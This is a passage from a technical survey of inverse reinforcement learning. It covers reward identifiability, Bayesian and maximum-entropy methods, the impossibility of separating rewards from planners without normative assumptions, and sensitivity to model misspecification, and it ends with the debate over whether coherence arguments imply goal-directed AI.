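The algorithm finds such a mixture by repeating two steps. It looks for weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t. If t is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for w and adds it to the list. The first step is an inverse reinforcement learning problem, and Abbeel and Ng note that it is the same problem as finding the widest gap between two sets of points, which support vector machines solve. They also give a variant that needs only projections. With k features, both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

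k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)),

and with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy loses at most ε if the observer has at least

m = 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

expert trajectories. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

Their first experiment used a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, a few of which had a random positive reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time, and γ was 0.99. The formula requires about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a loss of at most a tenth of the largest conceivable return. In the experiment, a few trajectories were enough to perform nearly as well as the expert, while three methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

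In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and it reproduced the style every time. The policies' weights mostly make sense. For the nice driver, collisions got −0.077 and the right lane 0.032. But the middle and left lanes got almost the same weight (0.0078 and 0.0077), although the driver had meant to prefer the middle lane to the left. For the nasty driver, collisions got 0.234, but the right and middle lanes also got positive weights, although that driver's stated aim didn't mention lanes. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

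### A prior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method gives each reward a probability before seeing any behaviour, then multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with that reward would have behaved as observed. With the likelihood written out for each recorded choice, this is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_t { exp(αQ*(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s_t, b)) },

where Q* is the Q-function of optimal behaviour under R, and α measures how reliably the agent picks the best action.

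Suppose an observer of the two-room house knows that R(A) = 0 and considers −1, 0 and 1 equally likely for R(B), with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent with R(B) = 1 heads for B on 71 per cent of its moves, an indifferent one on 50 per cent, and one with R(B) = −1 on 29 per cent. After ten moves that all head for B, the probability of R(B) = 1 is 97 per cent, that of R(B) = 0 is 3 per cent, and that of R(B) = −1 is 0.01 per cent. The constant reward, R(B) = 0, falls from 33 to 3 per cent because an indifferent agent would probably have gone to A at least once, so the observer doesn't have to exclude it in advance.

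The data can only separate rewards that predict different behaviour. Potential shaping does not change the likelihood of the observed moves, so an observer who starts out thinking that a reward is twice as probable as a shaped version of it will still think so after a million moves. The prior's influence on other questions fades as the data accumulate, but the choice between these two rewards always depends only on the prior.

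### The flattest distribution

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum entropy principle to the problem. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, because any other would commit the observer to patterns that the averages don't support. If actions have certain effects, the result is

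P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where f(τ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory τ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights w are the reward. The best ones make the demonstrations as probable as possible, and a computer can find them by climbing, since the logarithm of that probability has no false peaks. The slope at any point is the demonstrator's average features minus the model's.

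Suppose an agent starts in A and makes two moves, and the only feature is the number of moves that end in B. The possible trajectories are AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB. If the demonstrations average 1.5 such moves, the method gives the feature a weight of log 3, or about 1.10, and the four trajectories get probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. The method uses only this average from the data. If half of the demonstrations were ABA and half ABB, the average would still be 1.5, so the weight would be the same. The method would then predict that the agent stays in A on its first move a quarter of the time, even though it moved to B first in every demonstration.

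When outcomes are random, the original formula can predict that an agent will favour a gamble that loses on average. As Cao and colleagues write it, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.89. The winning trajectory gets a weight of 0.01 × exp(10), about 220, against 1 for the safe option, so the model predicts that the agent gambles 99.5 per cent of the time. An entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 would gamble 29 per cent of the time. Ziebart's later version of the method (2010) avoids this error by maximising a "causal" entropy.

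Cao and colleagues also argue that the original formula treats the demonstrator as myopic, because for an agent that discounts the future and acts forever, it amounts to assuming that every state has the same value. Their argument doesn't apply when the agent makes a fixed number of moves, rewards aren't discounted, and the effects of each move are deterministic. In that case, the formula weights each whole trajectory by its total reward, so a first move that leads to a large later reward is more probable.

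### Choosing the environments

Observing behaviour in a second environment adds data, rather than adding assumptions as a selection rule does. Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. The first is that no experiment can detect whether a state-only reward has been multiplied by a positive number or had a constant added to it, differences they regard as a matter of units. The second is the choice of experiment, which accounts for any other ambiguity. They rescale every non-constant reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1, and prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all environments exactly when their rescaled versions are equal.

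In their illustration, an agent in a maze takes the shortest route to a square x from everywhere. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and lies on a shortest route. The observer can build walls to make the agent choose between x and y. In one layout, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent stays at the square it reaches, the other squares have no reward and γ = 0.9, then y's reward is at least 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of x's.

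If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, a few experiments are enough. The method of Amin and Singh has two stages:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent in its current state and the other takes it to its partner, so its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs and halves the list of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.
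2. In every other state s, one action stays in s forever. The other leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p, and the agent can never leave either. The agent's choice shows whether R(s) is above or below 1 − p. Halving the remaining range each time locates R(s), and a single experiment does this for all states at once.

The second stage uses the break-even construction from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but relies on the agent's actions instead of its stated preferences. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. The guarantee assumes that the observer sees the agent's whole policy, and that the agent is exactly optimal and understands each new environment. It also assumes that the reward depends only on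 the state, is not the same in every state, and does not change between experiments.

Amin and Singh consider such freedom unrealistic. For an observer limited to a fixed set of environments, they propose choosing at each step the one whose least informative response would most shrink the volume of the set of remaining rewards. If the best possible strategy guarantees a certain reduction in n experiments, this greedy strategy comes within ε of that reduction in at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. Several rewards usually still remain at the end, and they choose among these with Ng and Russell's rule, using the smallest gap across all the environments for each state.

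### Two discount factors, or two experts

With noisy behaviour, a single additional environment can be enough. For an entropy-regularised agent, the rewards that fit a policy leave one free value v(s) per state, even when the observer knows λ and γ. The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't identify the rewards in models of repeated choice, and Magnac and Thesmar later showed what an observer has to assume to close the gap. Besides the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks, she must know the reward for one reference action in every state. If that reward is 0 for an action a₀, the formula for the reward turns into

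v(s) = −λ log π(a₀ | s) + γE[v(s') | s, a₀],

which has the form of a Bellman equation and therefore has exactly one solution.

But different assumptions single out very different reward functions. The table shows this for the agent in the two-room house that heads for B with probability 0.8 from either room, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. It lists the reward that follows from each of three assumptions, and how often an agent with that reward would head for B if γ were 0.5, or if someone rewired the house so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place.

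| Assumption | R(A, switch) | R(A, stay) | R(B, stay) | R(B, switch) | To B if γ = 0.5 | To B if rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room matters, and R(A) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 68% | 80% |
| "Stay" is worth 0 | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 | 99.9% | Almost never |
| "Switch" is worth 0 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 75% | 48% |

All three fit the original behaviour perfectly, but they disagree about both changes, so watching the agent after either change would help to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations usually settle the matter. Suppose the observer knows the policies of an agent under two discount factors, or in two environments with the same states and actions, and the reward is the same in both. Each policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and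 action, or |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. The pair identifies the reward up to an added constant if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The tilde marks the second discount factor and the second set of transition probabilities.

The two-room house passes this test for any two different positive discount factors, and also for the original and the new wiring at the same γ. An environment fails if all the actions in each room have the same effect. The agent then can't influence where it goes, so the observer can't learn from its choices how it values being in one room rather than another, however much γ changes. If no reward fits both policies, the observer can conclude that one of her assumptions is wrong.

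An observer can't change how much a person cares about the future, but she can announce that the task may end after each step. If it continues with probability 5/9, an agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as if γ were 0.5. The change in γ has to be large enough to distinguish the rewards in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be poorly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. If γ changes only from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent heads for B 79.8 and 79.9 per cent of the time under the first and third rewards in the table, respectively, and an observer would need hundreds of thousands of moves to tell them apart.

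The two policies can also come from two people. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies experts who share a reward but act in different environments. The condition is met when the matrix of coefficients in the equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where the one missing dimension corresponds to the added constant. In practice, the assumption of a shared reward is hard to justify. Two commuters who take different routes may live on different streets or have different tastes, but the method attributes the whole difference to the streets.

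A deadline can replace a second environment. On its last move, an agent with nothing to gain afterwards considers only the immediate reward, while on the move before that it also considers where it will end up. In the two-room house, an agent with the first reward in the table goes to either room with equal probability on its last move and heads for B with probability 0.8 on the move before. An agent that likes pressing particular buttons could head for B with probability 0.8 both times. Cao and colleagues extend a result of Kim and co-authors (2021) to show when this works. If each action's effect is certain, it is enough that the agent can reach every state from its starting state, can also stay in the starting state, and has a deadline far enough away. The reward function must stay the same at every step, and the observer must know any extra reward given at the end.

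If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough even without a deadline. Cao and colleagues prove that, when actions have deterministic effects, an entropy-regularised policy identifies such a reward up to a constant if and only if chains of alternatives link all the states. Two states are alternatives if the agent can reach either of them in one move from the same state. A house in which every move changes floors does not meet this condition. Adding c to every reward upstairs and subtracting c/γ from every reward downstairs leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because the changes cancel over each pair of moves. The observer can therefore compare rooms on the same floor but can't tell which floor is better.

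### Planning with every reward that fits

When the observer can't observe anything more, they can keep all the remaining rewards and look for a policy that does well across them. In the house with a door between every pair of rooms, suppose that only (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −5) remain when someone locks B. For a machine in A, staying loses 8.1 points if the first reward is correct, and going to C loses 45 if the second is correct. An observer who wants to limit the worst loss therefore keeps the machine in A.

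If she has probabilities for the two rewards, she can maximise the expected return instead. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy is then the optimal policy for the average reward. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average. In the example, the average reward for C is positive only if the first reward has a probability above 85 per cent, so the machine should go to C only in that case.

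In their 2025 paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli apply the same idea without a full prior. The feasible set is an unbounded cone, so an average over all of it doesn't exist. They therefore take a bounded part of the set and average the policies that the rewards in that part lead to in the new environment. They show that planning with the centre of that part gives this average policy, and they derive a formula for the centre and an algorithm that estimates it efficiently from demonstrations alone.

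The centre adds no information beyond what the behaviour provides. If every state-only reward with entries between −1 and 1 under which B is the best room counts equally, the average reward is −0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.25 for C. With B locked, A and C tie, because the observer knows nothing that favours either. She would break the tie differently if she had reason to think that most rooms are harmless and a few are terrible.

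The amount of data needed to estimate the whole set is known fairly exactly. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli's 2023 paper considers tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, where the observer can sample the effects of any action in any state. To come within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ, any method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

and sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 result has the same relation between error and sample size for a single vector of weights, but they assume a noisy demonstrator and known features.

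In large environments, the S² in the Metelli bound makes the method impractical. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) therefore replaces the question of whether a reward belongs to the feasible set with a measure of how well it fits, namely the return that the expert gives up under that reward,

max over π of V^π(s₀) − V^expert(s₀).

The gap is zero for feasible rewards and positive for others. If an expert starts in A and never leaves, the reward R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 has a gap of 9, and the reward R(A) = 1, R(B) = 0 has none. Estimating the gap for a proposed reward is much easier than estimating the whole set of feasible rewards. The paper gives algorithms with guarantees for environments too large to treat state by state, if the transitions have a suitable linear structure. The observer still has to decide which rewards to propose, because a constant reward has a gap of zero for every expert.

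## What if the agent does not choose optimally?

A doctoral student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that she acts optimally apart from random slips may have to conclude that she enjoys losing sleep over papers she doesn't submit. She more likely underestimated the work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish systematic error from noise. Random slips would make her early about as often as late, whereas habitually underestimating the work would make her late nearly every time.

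### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by two unknowns, its reward function R and its planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains everything that links what the agent wants to what it does, including its biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

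The methods described so far fix the planner p in advance, as exactly or noisily optimal, and solve for the reward function R. If p is unknown as well, behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner with p(R) = π, for example the one that returns π whatever the reward.

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. For the policy "go to B" in the two-room house, they are:

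| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for the other | It does exactly what it wants at every step |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for the other | It does what it most dislikes at every step |
| Return "go to B" whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and goes to B anyway |

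The first row uses the indicator reward, under which an agent that looks only one step ahead is still fully rational.

The construction in the second row works for any pair. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward R as p would treat −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. An agent that likes being in B and pursues it skilfully behaves just like one that dislikes being in B and is equally skilled at minimising its own reward. The two would also behave alike in every other environment, so the experiments that Amin and Singh designed for optimal agents can't distinguish them.

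A machine that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the return that a policy loses compared with the best one. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward function R with the largest gap D between the returns of the best and worst policies. The machine's policy falls somewhere in that gap, so its regret is at least D/2 either under R or under −R, which reverses the order of the policies. In the two-room house, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, D is 20, so every policy risks losing at least 10 if every reward function remains possible.

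### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They argue as follows:

1. Given a program for any compatible pair, one more line that applies p to R produces π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
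2. Given a program for π, a few lines produce each of the three pairs in the table. So these pairs are close to the minimum.
3. Given any pair (p, R), two minus signs produce (−p, −R). So the two are about equally complex.
4. Any pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than the human's policy.

The proof of the first three steps applies to any programming language in which these operations take at most some small number of bits, c. Without this restriction, someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair. The restriction seems fair, since minus signs and function calls are short in ordinary languages.

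However, two pairs that are "about equally complex" can have very different probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits makes one pair 1,024 times as probable as another. The third step allows a difference of up to c bits in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the prior gives a pair and its negative similar probabilities. It does suggest that any difference between their probabilities comes from details of the programming language, which have nothing to do with the agent.

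The fourth step is a conjecture, and it fails for some agents, such as a perfectly rational commuter in the city of ten thousand junctions. The shortest program for her policy probably works out the quickest route to the station from the street map, so it already contains a planner and a goal. The indicator reward needs that program plus a few lines to turn its output into ones and zeros. For her, no pair is simpler than the reasonable one, and only its negative, an agent that hates the station and minimises its reward, is as simple.

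Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to expect the conjecture to hold for people. First, a reasonable account has to cover how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so an account has to include choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, people have long looked for a simple rule for separating wishes from mistakes and haven't found one.

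These reasons make the conjecture plausible, but a brain might produce behaviour from fairly separate goals and planning processes. A short description of the behaviour could then have the same two parts, as it does for the commuter. It is therefore an open question whether simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't be relied on to find the right pair, because the negative pair is about as simple.

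Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If running time counts too, the pair with zero reward still scores as simple, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each pair in the table has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex doesn't rule out a pair that uses the first row of the table in some states and the third row in the rest.

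### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly attribute wishes and mistakes to each other, and they often agree on these attributions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Looking inside the agent may help, but that also requires assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, which only four tens can beat, and she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the tens. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact negatives of each other. If Alice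 were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But he would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no named variables to inspect.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, since an agent that always minimises the negative reward also plans consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions. The first was that the true reward is known in some tasks, so the machine can learn the planner there and use it to infer rewards in others. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In that case the machine first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together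 to fit the demonstrations.

The planner was a neural network, and the tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. The score was the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return.

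| What the machine assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
| The rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Only that the demonstrator plans consistently | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility argument. It is also a reason not to judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour. With the optimal demonstrator, the machine in the last row correctly predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The machine that assumed near-optimality predicted 64 per cent. Some squares have several equally good actions, which makes these scores hard to interpret, but the scores clearly don't track the quality of the inferred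 reward.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When they replaced it with an exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimality, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They conclude that the imprecision lowers the score by more than learning the biases raises it. Their results support this conclusion for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact algorithm beat both learning methods even when the demonstrator was biased. With noise added, the exact algorithm did worse than both methods for five of the six, and scored only 9 per cent for two of those five. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may well plan differently in different tasks.

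### A nearly right model can lose to a wrong one

Most observers will assume a roughly correct model of the agent's behaviour, rather than learn the planner from scratch, and hope that the reward they infer is roughly correct too.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned about this hope in 2017, in a piece that Shah and colleagues cite. They describe someone who does a dull task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys the task predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how she plans might predict three days off that she in fact works, and so get only 97 days right. An observer who chooses the more accurate model will wrongly conclude that she enjoys the task, and will expect her to refuse a short cut to the goal.

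Skalse and Abate turn the question of how wrong a model can be into a definition. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the true one, each taking a reward function to a policy. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees g(R*) and looks for a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). The model is misspecified if f and g differ. It is robust to this error if

- every R_H that the observer could infer is equivalent to R*;
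- every policy that g produces is one that f could also produce; and
- f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

A model of exact optimality tolerates no error. If the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, as Skalse and Abate assume, its policy depends only on which actions are optimal. If R_H and R* always had the same optimal actions, the model would predict the same policy from both, so the agent's policy would match the prediction from R* and the model would not be misspecified.

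The Boltzmann-rational model, which Ramachandran and Amir use, makes action probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)) and is much more robust. The observer still finds the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action with some probability and takes the optimal ones most often. Suppose a diner orders fish 60 per cent of the time, soup 30 per cent and pasta 10 per cent. She prefers pasta to soup, but orders soup more often because it is at the top of the menu. The observer correctly infers that she likes fish best, but wrongly infers that she prefers soup to pasta, so a machine acting for her will order soup when the fish runs out. To get the whole ranking right, the observer needs a model that is wrong about β at most, because an error in β only rescales the rewards.

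For entropy-regularised agents, the ranking likewise stays correct only if nothing but the weight on entropy is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places this model between the other two for finding the optimal policies. An entropy-regularised agent values keeping its options open, so the action it takes most often may not be the one that earns the most reward.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where actions make no difference. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) find the result for the discount factor somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose it more or less arbitrarily.

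The two-room house shows how a tiny error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 goes to B and stays there, but the observer believes that γ = 0.89. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly under his assumption:

| | Switch | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| In A | 200 | 21 |
| In B | −179 | 0 |

At γ = 0.89, leaving A at once is worth 200, and waiting one step first is worth 21 + 0.89 × 200 = 199. Leaving B gives a reward of −179 and leads to a future with a discounted value of only 178. But at the true γ of 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 210, and the optimal policy is to go to A and stay there. This happens because the reward contains a shaping term, with a potential of 200 in A, that cancels only at the discount factor the observer assumed. At 0.9, the term adds a net 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every step that ends in A, which outweighs the penalty of 1 for departing from the observed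 policy.

A wrong transition probability causes similar errors through next-state redistribution. Restricting the observer to rewards that depend only on the state would have prevented the error from the wrong discount factor in this house, but not in the row of three rooms.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how large the error in the inferred reward can be, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Their measure of the distance between rewards ignores shaping, redistribution and scale, and it gives opposite rewards the maximum distance of 1. By this measure, no continuous behavioural model guarantees that a small change in the observed policy causes only a small change in the inferred reward. For example, an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and R(A) = 0 heads for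 B on 50.2 per cent of its moves if R(B) = 0.01 and on 49.8 per cent if R(B) = −0.01, so opposite rewards produce almost identical policies.

Skalse and Abate point out that their proof of this last result relies on agents that hardly care about anything, which an observer can reasonably exclude by setting a minimum size for the reward. The results for γ and the transition probabilities are harder to dismiss, but they are also worst cases. They show that some reward leads the observer badly astray, but not how often this happens.

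According to Skalse and Abate, wrong behavioural models also led to large errors in the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), and the errors shrank as the models improved. The paper describes a case in which a bias helps the observer. A person has two rewards within reach, but a hole nearby makes going for either of them too risky. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist heads for the larger one. An observer who knows that she is an optimist learns more from her than from the rational person, but one who thinks she is rational will misjudge how much she wants the reward.

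### Rewards from demonstrators known to be imperfect

An observer may be unable to say how people go wrong but still have some idea of how far they fall short. In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues replace the behavioural model with a number for each demonstrator, an upper limit ε on the return that the demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator loses more than their limit under it. In terms of occupancy measures, with d_k for demonstrator k, the condition is

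max over d of r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

All rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over the state-action pairs, which gives the limits a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink.

The observer may recover the optimal policy even if every demonstrator is far from optimal. Suppose a job consists of two tasks, each with three methods. In each task, one method earns a point and the others earn nothing. Method 1 earns the point in both tasks, but the observer doesn't know this. He watches four workers. Two use method 1 in the first task, but in the second, one of them uses method 2 and the other uses method 3. Of the other two, one uses method 2 in the first task and the other uses method 3, and both use method 1 in the second. The observer knows only that each worker loses at most one point out of two.

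There are nine possible reward functions. If method 2 were right in both tasks, the worker who uses methods 1 and 3 would lose two points, which is more than the limit allows. The same check excludes every other reward function except the true one. This works only if the workers make different mistakes. If the observer had seen only the workers who use methods 1 and 2, in either order, he couldn't have excluded the reward function under which method 2 is right in both tasks.

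Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. They measure the error by how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward that remains feasible. If some mixture of the demonstrators has occupancy measure d and average limit ε, and the optimal policy has occupancy measure d*, this loss is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. The bound holds because no reward exceeds 1, so moving from d to d* can't change the return by more than that sum. The second guarantee doesn't require the demonstrators to be near-optimal, even as a mixture. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator who is close to their limit under a correct reward would exceed it under the wrong one.

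They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average loss of the optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the recovered scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

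These results depend on a selection rule as well as the limits, because a constant reward is always feasible. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators' average return furthest above that of a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse.

The limits are themselves a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They exclude the agent that skilfully pursues what it hates, because it would lose far more than a small ε, but the observed behaviour can't show that the limits are correct. The observer may exclude the true reward by setting them too low, or exclude hardly anything by setting them too high. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

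## Does a fitting reward function show that the agent has a goal?

A fitting reward function is not in itself evidence of a goal, because the indicator reward fits any deterministic policy. This point became important in a dispute about advanced AI, in which some argue from the axioms of rational preference that very capable systems will pursue goals.

### From rational preferences to goals

Here, an agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms or similar conditions. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that incoherent agents waste what they value. For example, a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco has spent $150 to end up where she started. Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to remove any waste that people could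 easily predict, so a highly optimised agent should look to us like one that maximises expected utility.

An agent whose behaviour fits a reward function is not necessarily goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A very capable goal-directed agent would be dangerous if those outcomes differed from the ones people want.

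Rohin Shah, who also led the experiments on learning a demonstrator's biases, rejects the step from maximising utility to being goal-directed. Grace illustrates his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Take the utility function that gives 1 if the creature does what it in fact does after each possible history of the world, and 0 otherwise. The twitching creature maximises this function perfectly. It might also want the universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included, or it might be indifferent to everything. She sets out the argument roughly as follows:

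1. Any observable behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility.
2. So knowing that a creature maximises expected utility tells us nothing about how it will behave.
3. In particular, it doesn't tell us that the creature is goal-directed, unless all behaviour counts as goal-directed.

If "goal-directed" describes all behaviour, it also describes harmless behaviour. Calling an AI goal-directed then doesn't imply that it is dangerous, so this broad definition can't support the warning about AI.

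The vNM theorem doesn't conflict with this. Its axioms restrict how an agent ranks lotteries, and an observer who could ask the agent to compare many lotteries might well find that it violates them. But an observer who only watches the agent sees one history, and can always construct a ranking that puts that history first.

### Coherent about what?

Ngo thinks Shah is broadly right, and traces the problem to the meaning of "coherent". The vNM axioms concern preferences between hypothetical lotteries at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what people would see an agent do over time. To connect the two, one has to decide what the utility function assigns numbers to.

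Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, though she could have stayed in each city. If the reward function assigns rewards to states of the world at an instant, she is incoherent. San Jose must be worth at least $50 more to her than San Francisco, Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley, so San Francisco must be worth at least $150 more than itself.

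If the utility function assigns numbers to whole histories, an agent who pays to end up where she started may simply prefer histories that include the round trip. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has not been cheated. Every sequence of choices is coherent on this definition, so calling an agent coherent gives no information about it.

The definition in terms of states has content, but Ngo finds two serious problems with it. First, it excludes some ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether that has happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely believing he has played the rest. Second, the definition loses its content once states are described in full, because nobody ever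 returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip, so her choices no longer form a circle.

In everyday life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though she now remembers having refused. An observer can likewise call the traveller's round trip inconsistent by deciding that only her location and money matter, and that she prefers more money to less. But no coherence theorem specifies what matters, and Ngo concludes that it would be better to give up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and use the openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still broadly stood by the argument.

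### Pressure towards coherence

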